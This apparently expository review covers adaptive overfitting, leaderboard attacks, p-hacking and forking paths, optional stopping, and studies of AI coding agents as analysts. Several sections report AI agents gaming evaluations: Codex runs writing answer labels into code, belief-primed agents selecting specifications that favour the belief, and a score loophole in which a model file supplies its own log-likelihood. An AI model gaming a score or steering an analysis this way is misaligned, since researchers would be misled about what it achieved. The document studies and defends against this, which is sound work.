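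A correction can also miss luck that a model inherits from its parent. Suppose the best of 100 first-round models looks 25 nats too good, and the system then writes 100 variants of it whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The winner of the second round will look about 33 nats too good, but a correction based on the spread among the variants would remove only 7.5 of them. Adding up the corrections from each round, as in forward search, would recover the rest if the system had recorded every candidate and its parent. This is harder in DisCo, where each prompt contains two earlier models and the system moves strong models between 10 separate populations. Near-copies can make the correction too large, because they raise the number of candidates without adding independent chances to be lucky.

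The correction therefore can't be applied unchanged to an AI search, and no one appears to have tested it on one. It is easier to apply Freedman's approach, which is to run the whole search on data with no signal and see how well the winning model scores. A hundred such runs of DisCo would take four to eight days on the two graphics cards used in its paper.

Description length avoids the problem in principle. Suppose the rules for writing down models are fixed in advance, and every constant is part of the description. Take any proper model's log-likelihood and subtract the length of its description in nats. The probability that any such model still beats the true model's log-likelihood by at least t nats is at most e⁻ᵗ. This bound covers every model the rules can describe, so it doesn't matter how many the system tried or what it learned during the search. However, describing a page of Python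 can take hundreds of nats, so the penalty can be large. Basing the description length on a language model's probability of writing each program could reduce the penalty for sensible programs, provided that the prompt doesn't include the data or any earlier scores.

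## Held-out scores under repeated testing

The coin program with 1, 1, 0 typed into it scores perfectly on those three flips. But if three new flips come up 0, 1, 1, its held-out score is minus infinity, because it assigned the first of them a probability of zero. The program with the uniform prior assigns heads a probability of 3/5 on each new flip and scores −0.65 per flip.

This protection depends on the programmer not knowing the new flips, and a reported score reveals some information about them. Suppose an agent cannot see three held-out flips but can submit a program and read its score, the total log-probability of the flips. It submits a proper model in which the odds of heads are e to 1 on the first flip, e² to 1 on the second and e⁴ to 1 on the third. Compared with the record 0, 0, 0, heads (recorded as 1) on the first flip raises the score by 1 nat, on the second by 2 and on the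 third by 4. If the score is 3 nats above that of 0, 0, 0, the flips must be 1, 1, 0, and the agent can write them into its next program.

An agent that simply keeps the changes that raise its score still learns about the test set, though more slowly. This leads to adaptive overfitting, in which the models fit the particular test points and their scores overstate how well they would predict new data.

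### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule gives a forecast q a score S(q, y) once the outcome y is known. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution h, no forecast has a better average score than h itself:

Σ h(y) S(h, y) ≥ Σ h(y) S(q, y), for every forecast q

A score is strictly proper if only the forecast q = h maximizes its expected value under h. The log score, log q(y), is strictly proper. Using the probability q(y) itself as the score would not be proper, because for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an honest forecast would average 0.52 and a forecast of certain heads would average 0.60.

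The guarantee holds only if the forecast's probabilities add up to one and the data are fresh. The data must be fresh because the inequality concerns the average over everything the process might produce. On a fixed test set, the best forecast is the one that matches that set. If a fair coin gives 13 heads in 20 test flips, a model with θ = 0.65 scores about 0.05 nats per flip better than the true model on those 20 flips, but on average about 0.05 nats per flip worse on new ones.

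### AutoStan

In AutoStan, an agent repeatedly tests its models against one small held-out set. The agent is Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, given 56 lines of general instructions and a short description of the data. It edits a Stan file, runs the scoring script, reads the score and the sampler's warnings, and keeps or reverts the edit. It stops after three edits in a row without improvement, or after 20 programs. Dürr reports the held-out score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

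| Dataset | Test points | True process | First program | Chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, 8 training points each | 40 | 1.494 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 20 groups, 40 training points each | 200 | 1.404 | 1.404 | 1.401 |
| 15 groups, each with its own slope | 75 | 1.263 | 1.818 | 1.274 |
| Curve with outliers, small | 30 | 0.944 | 2.248 | 1.124 |
| Curve with outliers, large | 200 | 1.144 | 2.159 | 1.226 |
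| German football results | 99 | unknown | 1.566 | 1.543 |

The large improvements reflect real structure in the data. On the larger outlier dataset, the agent replaced a straight line with a cubic curve and normal errors with heavier-tailed ones, which improved the score by 0.84 nats per point. It later switched to a wave and recovered the wave's true frequency. The final model slightly outperformed TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, which scored 1.250.

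The small improvements are less trustworthy. In the larger grouped dataset, each group has its own mean, and the noise is normal with the same spread in every group. The agent's first program had this form and scored 1.4036, slightly better than the true process's 1.4039. On new data it should score about 0.012 worse than the true process, because it has to estimate 20 means from 40 points each, so its test score was lucky from the start. The agent then kept four more edits, which brought the score to 1.4014. Two of them added features that the true process lacks: a separate noise level for each group, and heavier tails. The agent checked the heavier tails by removing them, and the score got worse by 0.002, but it ran this check on the same 200 points where adding them had improved the score.

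The chosen model scores better than the true model by half a nat in total over the test set. Dürr calls this difference statistically meaningless and probably a sign of mild overfitting.

In the dataset with varying slopes, the true relationship in each group is a straight line. The agent's third program had this form and scored 1.307. The agent then added a curve for each group, and later replaced the curves with lines that bend at zero. This last form is wrong, but it scored 1.274 on these 75 points, which is better than the third program's score, though it did not beat the true process.

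With real data, there is no known true process to compare the model against. The last accepted edit to the football model gave each team its own home advantage and improved the score by 0.003 per match. Dürr then reports which clubs benefit most from playing at home, with Dortmund first. The feature is plausible, but the gain is about as large as the gain from the agent's edits to the grouped data.

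### A score that the model file supplies

Dürr's claim that an agent cannot game the score with over- or underconfident predictions is true on average for normalised forecasts and fresh data. But the agent's own Stan file supplies the `log_lik` values, and Dürr describes no check that they are normalised. A file that set every `log_lik` value to 100 would score −100.

The script also has to pass the test responses to the Stan program, which needs them to calculate `log_lik`. The agent cannot open the test file, but a program it writes could include those responses in the fit. The score would then not measure prediction, even if every density in the list were correctly normalised.

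The design allows these loopholes, but there is no sign that the agent used them. A bonus term could have raised a score far above that of the true process, whereas the largest margin over the true process in the synthetic datasets was 0.0025. The danger is greater when the score is a training reward, as in the Stan experiment, where held-out points did not stop likelihood hacking.

Dürr did normalise the output of TabPFN. Its built-in density function returns unnormalised values, so he calculated densities from its cumulative probabilities instead. The library that Tedesco and Finazzi used calculates densities itself, and a script could do the same for the agent's models. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents that follows this principle. An outside program does all the scoring, and agents never report their own results.

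### How repeated scores add up

Even a correctly calculated score reveals some information about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* with an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and predicts each label by a majority vote of the kept lists. These lists match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

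With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the best single list would get about 52% right, and the vote would get about 57%. Both would get 50% on any other labels. With k submissions, the vote's advantage grows with the square root of k, while the best single list's advantage grows only with the square root of log k.

An analyst can do much the same by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 random variables and a random label, split into 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows. The analyst in the simulation used the held-out rows to check each variable, and dropped those whose correlation with the label was weak or changed sign between the two sets. A classifier built from 500 of the remaining variables scored over 63% on the held-out rows, although no classifier could have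 a true accuracy above 50%.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. For each question, the algorithm

- calculates the average on both the training data and the held-out data;
- returns the training average if the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise;
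- otherwise returns the held-out average plus noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
- stops answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose results hold up learns only that the two averages agree. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single held-out point, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. With m questions, a budget of B, a tolerated error of τ and a failure probability of β, the number of held-out points required is of the order of

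(B / τ²) × log(m / β)

and for large budgets a different analysis replaces B with roughly its square root. The number of questions matters little because it enters through a logarithm. The expensive part is the number of times the analyst overfits the training data.

The theorem's constants are so large that, taken literally, it requires about 17 million held-out rows to keep 1,000 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use. With looser settings, their algorithm prevented the overfitting in the simulation using only 10,000 held-out rows, though its answers could be off by up to 0.04. It also still found a good classifier when 20 of the variables were related to the label.

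The theorem does not apply to unclipped log scores, because one bad prediction can lower a log score without limit. Clipping the score at some minimum would fix that, but the clipped score would no longer fully penalise extreme overconfidence.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best model so far, which is an easier problem. The Ladder of Blum and Hardt uses a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and a step size η. For each submission:

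```
if loss < best - η:  best = loss, rounded to a multiple of η
report best
```

When a submission fails to improve the loss by a full step, the participant learns only that it failed. The loss can improve by a full step only about 1/η times, so relatively few sequences of reports are possible. Each sequence determines which models the participant submits. Blum and Hardt list every model that could be submitted under any of these sequences and apply the usual error bound to all of them at once.

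With the best step size, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test points. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test points, the error is at most about 0.16 with 95% confidence. Halving this bound takes about eight times as much test data. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n), so a better guarantee may be possible.

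Their practical version automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Their attack biased its scores only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so it did little harm to honest competitors.

AutoStan keeps any improvement, even one of 0.0001. Judging by its published scores, a Ladder with a step of 0.01 would have rejected all four later model edits on the larger grouped dataset. The Ladder would still have accepted the bent lines, which scored 0.017 better than the last model it would have accepted. On a test set of 75 points, an accidental gain can be larger than a step that looks strict.

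The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the best scores the Ladder releases to build up a model variable by variable. It proposes releasing a resampled estimate instead. Participants with several accounts can also combine what they learn from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that maintaining the same accuracy with M accounts takes about M times as much test data. Parallel agents that share their results would raise the same problem.

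### Human competitors overfitted less than theory allows

Ordinary research overfits far less than the worst case these theorems cover. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had tested models on for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking barely changed. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the later models, which were tuned most to the old test sets, should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

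*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform that splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, the typical difference was at most about one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

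Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large differences between public and private scores. One was not split randomly, three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples, and the fifth had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as clear cases of adaptive overfitting, since small sets also produce large differences by chance. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Test sets in statistical modelling can be far smaller, and AutoStan's have between 30 and 200 examples.

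### Agents that test hundreds of models

AI agents can submit far more models than a person can. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, the coding-agent loop that inspired AutoStan, completed 700 experiments in his own run, according to the publisher O'Reilly. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

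The most direct measurement for agents is reassuring, at least for large test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents worked for up to several hundred rounds and saw only their scores on a hidden validation set. Scores on a separate set, which the agents never saw, rose and fell with the validation scores on all eight tasks.

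Bertran and colleagues explain this by the simplicity of the winning strategies. A fresh agent given the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) came within 5% of the original model's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short cannot carry many peculiarities of the validation set. The agents did just as well when the researchers replaced the numerical score with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which reports only whether a model is the best so far.

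One-bit feedback allows a simple guarantee for accuracy. If an agent may submit T models and improve at most seven times, there are as many possible histories leading to the seventh improvement as there are ways to choose six positions from T − 1. For 50 models that is about 14 million, and the error bound depends on the logarithm of this number.

| Models submitted | Test points | Guaranteed error, 95% confidence |
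|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.1 percentage points |
| 50 | 200 | 23.5 percentage points |

Bertran and colleagues give the first row, and the other two follow from their formula. Making a hundred times as many submissions weakens the guarantee less than shrinking the test set to one twenty-fifth of its size. The good record of human competitors therefore probably carries over to agents that make thousands of queries, provided the test set is large and the feedback is sparse. That record is much less reassuring for statistical models of small datasets, where no one appears to have measured adaptive overfitting on a similar scale.

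Agents can also inflate a score when they can see the examples it is computed from. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the separate test result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. But agents can overfit without being told to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write software that identifies Quran verses in noisy transcripts. The score came from transcripts the agents could read, and a failure report printed the right answers. All three Codex runs wrote verse numbers into the code, between 19 and 41 per run, while the Claude runs included none.

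Askarbekuly and colleagues then held back 107 of the 258 recordings, told both agents about the hidden set, removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Isolation was necessary because an earlier Codex run had found another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The agents' solutions no longer contained typed-in verses, but we can't tell which changes mattered because the researchers made all four at once. Codex still tuned heavily to the visible recordings. In one run, its error was 0.008 on those and 0.087 on the hidden ones, though its hidden score was still good.

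The simplest defence is to let the agent see one set of scores and choose the final model with another. *AIRA_2* divides the hidden labels this way and keeps a third set for the final test. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) goes further by using validation results that the agent never sees to decide when to stop and which version to keep. Shin (2026) evaluates economic forecasting methods on a separate holdout after the agents' search ends. Dividing only 75 test points, however, makes the scores on each part too noisy to detect small differences. Cross-validation, which Dürr suggests as a remedy, uses the data more efficiently but still allows adaptive overfitting if the agent sees the score every round.

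### Test data that the language model has already seen

None of these methods helps if the language model learned the test data during its training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have memorised parts of the public validation sets, although the agents' gradual improvement suggests they were not relying on memorised data.

The football test in AutoStan has the same weakness. The 2024/25 season ended ten months before the paper appeared, so the model's training data may have included the results. Hiding the column names does not fully prevent the agent from recognizing the data. In an earlier run, it inferred from paired small counts alone that the data were sports results. Dürr's synthetic datasets avoid this problem, as would real data collected after the model's training ended.

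## P-hacking and forking paths among human researchers

Researchers could inflate evidence through repeated testing long before AI systems wrote statistical models. In psychology and much of social science, whether a result looks publishable usually depends on its p-value. This is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a single test fixed in advance therefore gives a significant result at most 5% of the time.

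Three coin flips can never be significant evidence against a fair coin. Even the most extreme results, three heads or three tails, have a p-value of 0.25, because a fair coin gives one or the other a quarter of the time. Nine heads in ten flips is significant, because only 22 of a fair coin's 1,024 equally likely sequences have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so p = 0.021. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

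### Four liberties

A specification is one set of analysis choices, covering the data, the variables, the model and the test. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting one because its result is significant. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how much this raises the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two groups. They then counted how often a researcher allowed four common liberties would find at least one significant result.

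| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test each one and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
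| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The four liberties can be combined into 72 analyses of one experiment. Many of these give similar answers, so the chance that at least one produces a false positive is about the same as for 18 independent tests. A stricter threshold helps less than it seems to, because at p < 0.01 the false-positive rate is still more than 20 times the intended 1%.

The more often researchers test their data while still collecting it, the more likely they are to find a false effect. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after each additional one, up to 50, finds a false effect 22% of the time.

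Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. According to their birth dates, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). Everything in the short write-up was true, but it left out a third group, who had heard a children's song, and about ten other questions the students had answered. The researchers had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

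Researchers were p-hacking before the practice had that name. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall in *False-Positive Citations* that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance. They had thought of it as a minor offence, like jaywalking, until simulations showed how much harm it did.

### One test, many possible paths

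The simulated researcher runs many tests and hides most of them. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the p-value can be just as wrong when a researcher runs only one test. If the researcher fixes the analysis choices φ before seeing the data y, the test result is T(y; φ) and the 5% error rate holds. If the choices depend on the data, the result is T(y; φ(y)). The 5% rate is then no longer guaranteed, because the error rate is an average over all the data that could have occurred, and different data would have led to a different test.

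Gelman and Loken's main example is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The data came from 100 internet volunteers and 24 college students. Beall and Tracy said they set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But that hypothesis could have been tested in several ways. A difference in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all the other days, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, the second comparison, which leaves those days out, would have seemed the natural choice.

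In a simplified version, suppose fertility has no influence on clothing, and a researcher looks at both samples but tests only the one with the larger difference. Each sample has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the one test the researcher runs has a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the stated 5%. If the researcher also picks the more striking of two colours, and the colours vary independently, the rate is 18.5%.

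Counting the analyses therefore doesn't solve the problem. The American Statistical Association stated in 2016 that valid conclusions require knowing how many analyses a researcher conducted. Gelman (2016) replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that this was not enough, because one must also know which analyses the researcher would have conducted if the data had been different.

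Gelman and Loken reject the objection that it is unfair to fault researchers for analyses they never ran. They argue that a p-value is itself a claim about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what they would have done with different data. They are more sympathetic to a researcher who admits that other data would have led to another paper, and says that a paper should report what the data show. They consider this a reasonable way to explore, but the researcher can then no longer say that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

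*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) describes how Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with every analysis choice fixed in advance. Based on the first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

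### How far defensible analyses spread

Gelman and Loken can only guess what other researchers would have done with the same data. Many-analyst studies make this observable by giving many teams the same dataset and question. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of 29 teams that examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect in either direction.

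The teams' estimates were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and they ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. That range overstates the disagreement. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was almost uninformative, and 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.1 and 1.5. The teams disagreed more about statistical significance than about the size of the effect. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but only one found the result statistically significant, because they calculated the uncertainty differently. The teams also used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the teams' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences.

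In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team submitted a plan before running its models, and every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, so nobody needed a significant result. The teams produced 1,253 usable models. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

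Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and tried to predict the teams' estimates from these decisions. The decisions and the researchers' characteristics together left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) gives several reasons not to find this alarming. The survey asked about six policies, from pensions to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses at once. Much of the variation was between models from the same team. Most estimates were also close to zero, which agrees with the earlier study that the teams began by reproducing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) respond that they were trying to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for it, rather than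 to replicate that study or find the best test. Taken together, these points make the experiment good evidence that a vague hypothesis permits contradictory results, but weaker evidence that analysts would disagree about a precise one.

Researchers still disagree about whether the teams' opinions influenced their choices. Using the same experiment, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that teams in favour of immigration got more positive estimates than teams against it. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But the raw averages were close, at 0.014 and −0.019, and the gap became large only after adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but found that the association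 depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. The finding of bias thus seems to have depended on a fragile model specification.

Both experiments used complicated observational data, which leave analysts unusual freedom. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) gives a more representative picture. The researchers sampled 100 published studies, chose one claim from each, and had at least five analysts retest it on the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. The analysts had seen the published study, which may have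 led some to use similar methods and others to look for a different answer.

Replacing one defensible specification with another rarely reversed the sign of a finding, but it removed the finding about a quarter of the time. This gives a rough idea of how much room there is for p-hacking. A researcher who wants a significant result can often find a defensible specification that produces one.

### Stopping when the Bayes factor looks good

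Some psychologists have proposed replacing p-values with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods on the same data. For the flips 1, 1, 0, it is 1.5 in favour of a fair coin over a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform prior. Someone who gave the two models certain odds before seeing the data should multiply those odds by the Bayes factor to get their new odds. Researchers often treat a Bayes factor of 3 as the point where evidence starts to matter.

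Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin up to ten times, calculates the Bayes factor for a coin of unknown bias over a fair one after every flip, and stops if it reaches 3. Four identical flips at the start are enough, since they give 3.2. Seven heads and one tail in eight flips, or the reverse, are also enough, since they give 3.6. The researcher gets a Bayes factor of at least 3 against the fair coin in 15.6% of such experiments, compared with 2.1% for someone who calculates it only after the tenth flip.

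The chance of a false alarm is limited, however. If the coin is fair, the Bayes factor against it has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 3, and at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how many flips there are. By contrast, someone who computes a p-value after every flip and never stops is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even if the coin is fair.

Jeffrey Rouder made a stronger claim in *Optional Stopping: No Problem for Bayesians* (2014). He simulated experiments in which each hypothesis was true half the time, and found that the Bayes factors still matched the actual odds between the hypotheses when the researcher stopped at a favourable moment. The coin example shows why. The first four flips match for 12.5% of fair coins and for 40% of coins whose bias is drawn from the uniform prior. The ratio, 3.2, is the Bayes factor, and it doesn't depend on whether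 the researcher intended to stop there. Stopping early produces more false alarms, but the Bayes factor reported for each one is modest enough to allow for them.

Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied in *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians* (2021) that this depends on the prior. Rouder's simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analyst used, but most researchers use a default prior that nobody literally believes. If every biased coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, 15.5% of biased coins give four identical flips, and the true ratio is 1.2 instead of 3.2. That error comes from the prior and would be just as large in an experiment planned to last four flips.

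Optional stopping causes a separate problem when the prior depends on the plan of the experiment. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, is different for a coin if the experimenter fixes the number of flips than if they flip until they get a fixed number of heads. It is different again if they stop when the result looks good. The same flips then have different Bayes factors under different stopping plans, which Rouder's argument was supposed to rule out.

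Rouder's argument seems sound to me when the two models have ordinary priors and are written down before the first flip. It does not cover someone who rewrites a model after seeing some of the flips and then scores the revised model on those same flips.

### Reporting only the best Bayes factor

Leaving out results is more damaging than stopping early. Uri Simonsohn, one of the three researchers behind the Beatles experiment, argued in *Posterior-Hacking* (2014) that selective reporting invalidates Bayesian results just as it invalidates p-values. Suppose a researcher flips 20 fair coins ten times each and reports only the coin with the most lopsided result. The chance that its Bayes factor for bias is at least 3 is 35%, which is above the one-in-three limit for a single coin, and with 100 coins the chance rises to 89%.

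The reported number is a correct Bayes factor for that coin, but the researcher's real hypothesis was that one of the 20 coins was biased, without saying which. The Bayes factor for that hypothesis is the average of the 20 coins' Bayes factors. Suppose the reported coin landed heads nine times, giving a Bayes factor of 9.3, and the other 19 landed heads five times each, giving 0.37 each. The average is then 0.8, so the full data slightly favour the view that every coin is fair. Gelman and Loken make the same point about published comparisons, arguing that a correct Bayesian analysis has to include the ones the researcher did not highlight.

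Simmons and colleagues rejected Bayesian methods as a cure for p-hacking because they also give researchers a new set of analyses to try, and each one requires choosing a prior. For example, narrowing a uniform prior on the probability of heads to the range from 0.5 to 1 after seeing nine heads in ten flips raises the Bayes factor from 9.3 to 18.5.

A conventional prior can also mislead. Gelman and Loken discuss a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). A flat prior on the true success rate gives a probability of over 99% that the students could beat chance. Few people would believe that extrasensory perception is that probable, and Gelman and Loken reject the flat prior because no earlier experiment had reliably achieved such a success rate.

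## AI analysts compared with human researchers

An AI agent is a language model that can run code and act on the results. Agents can now take a dataset and a question, choose the variables, fit the models and write the report, so researchers have begun to repeat many-analyst studies with agents in place of people. Most of these agents run ordinary regressions and report p-values or a verdict on a hypothesis, instead of writing models to maximise a marginal likelihood. But researchers can record every specification an agent tries and test how the result changes when they change one paragraph of the instructions, both of which are rarely possible in studies of people.

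### Agents given only a belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) chose four questions on which published studies disagree, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent (Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6) received the data, the question and a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, could see the results of all earlier rounds, and then picked one of the 100 specifications for its report. For each question, twenty agents received one belief and twenty received the opposing belief, giving 160 reports in total.

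On the immigration question, the agents analyzed the same survey data as the 73 human teams. Agents with a pro-immigration belief reported more positive effects than agents with an anti-immigration belief, by an average of 0.020. The gap between human researchers with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. That comparison is weak because the human figure comes from the disputed analysis by Borjas and Breznau, but the finding that the agents differed doesn't depend on it. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008.

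The agents' results differed even more in how certain they looked. The gap in Z statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 between the agents and 0.6 between the researchers.

Miao and colleagues used the agents' complete logs to split the gap into two parts, exploration and selection. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap then widened from round to round through exploration, as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. Selection added to the gap at the end, when each group chose specifications that were closer to its belief than its average specification in the tenth round. Both parts contributed substantially on all four questions.

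One thing the agents could explore was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative effects, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents. Two agents with opposing beliefs also interpreted almost the same small negative estimates from a simple regression differently. The anti-immigration agent took them as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries, which it planned to control for. Those controls made a negative result somewhat more likely, but the agent had nine more rounds to try other specifications.

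A list of all 100 specifications exposes selection, but it isn't enough to correct the result, because after ten rounds of exploration the list itself is biased towards the belief.

Reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and looked for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, working in threes, passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%) by majority vote. These pass rates show that the faults were hard to see, but passing review is a loose standard of quality. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers with these pass rates would agree about that often by chance. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that accounts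 for most reports passing, and by that measure the agreement is moderate.

### Instructions to look for support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the football-referee data that Silberzahn and colleagues had used, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. They varied the prompt, in which they called the hypothesis implausible, presented it neutrally, called it plausible, asked for supporting specifications within normal practice, or openly encouraged p-hacking. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, which left the agents less freedom than human teams usually have.

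A language model audited the full transcripts of 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed between the most sceptical prompt and the most confirmation-seeking one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial.

The audit excluded 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Some of the excluded runs had searched for a favourable specification after seeing results, or dropped part of the sample. But the exclusion rate is a poor measure of p-hacking because it also includes runs that failed, especially with the two Qwen models, which often cut their reports short or confused the variables.

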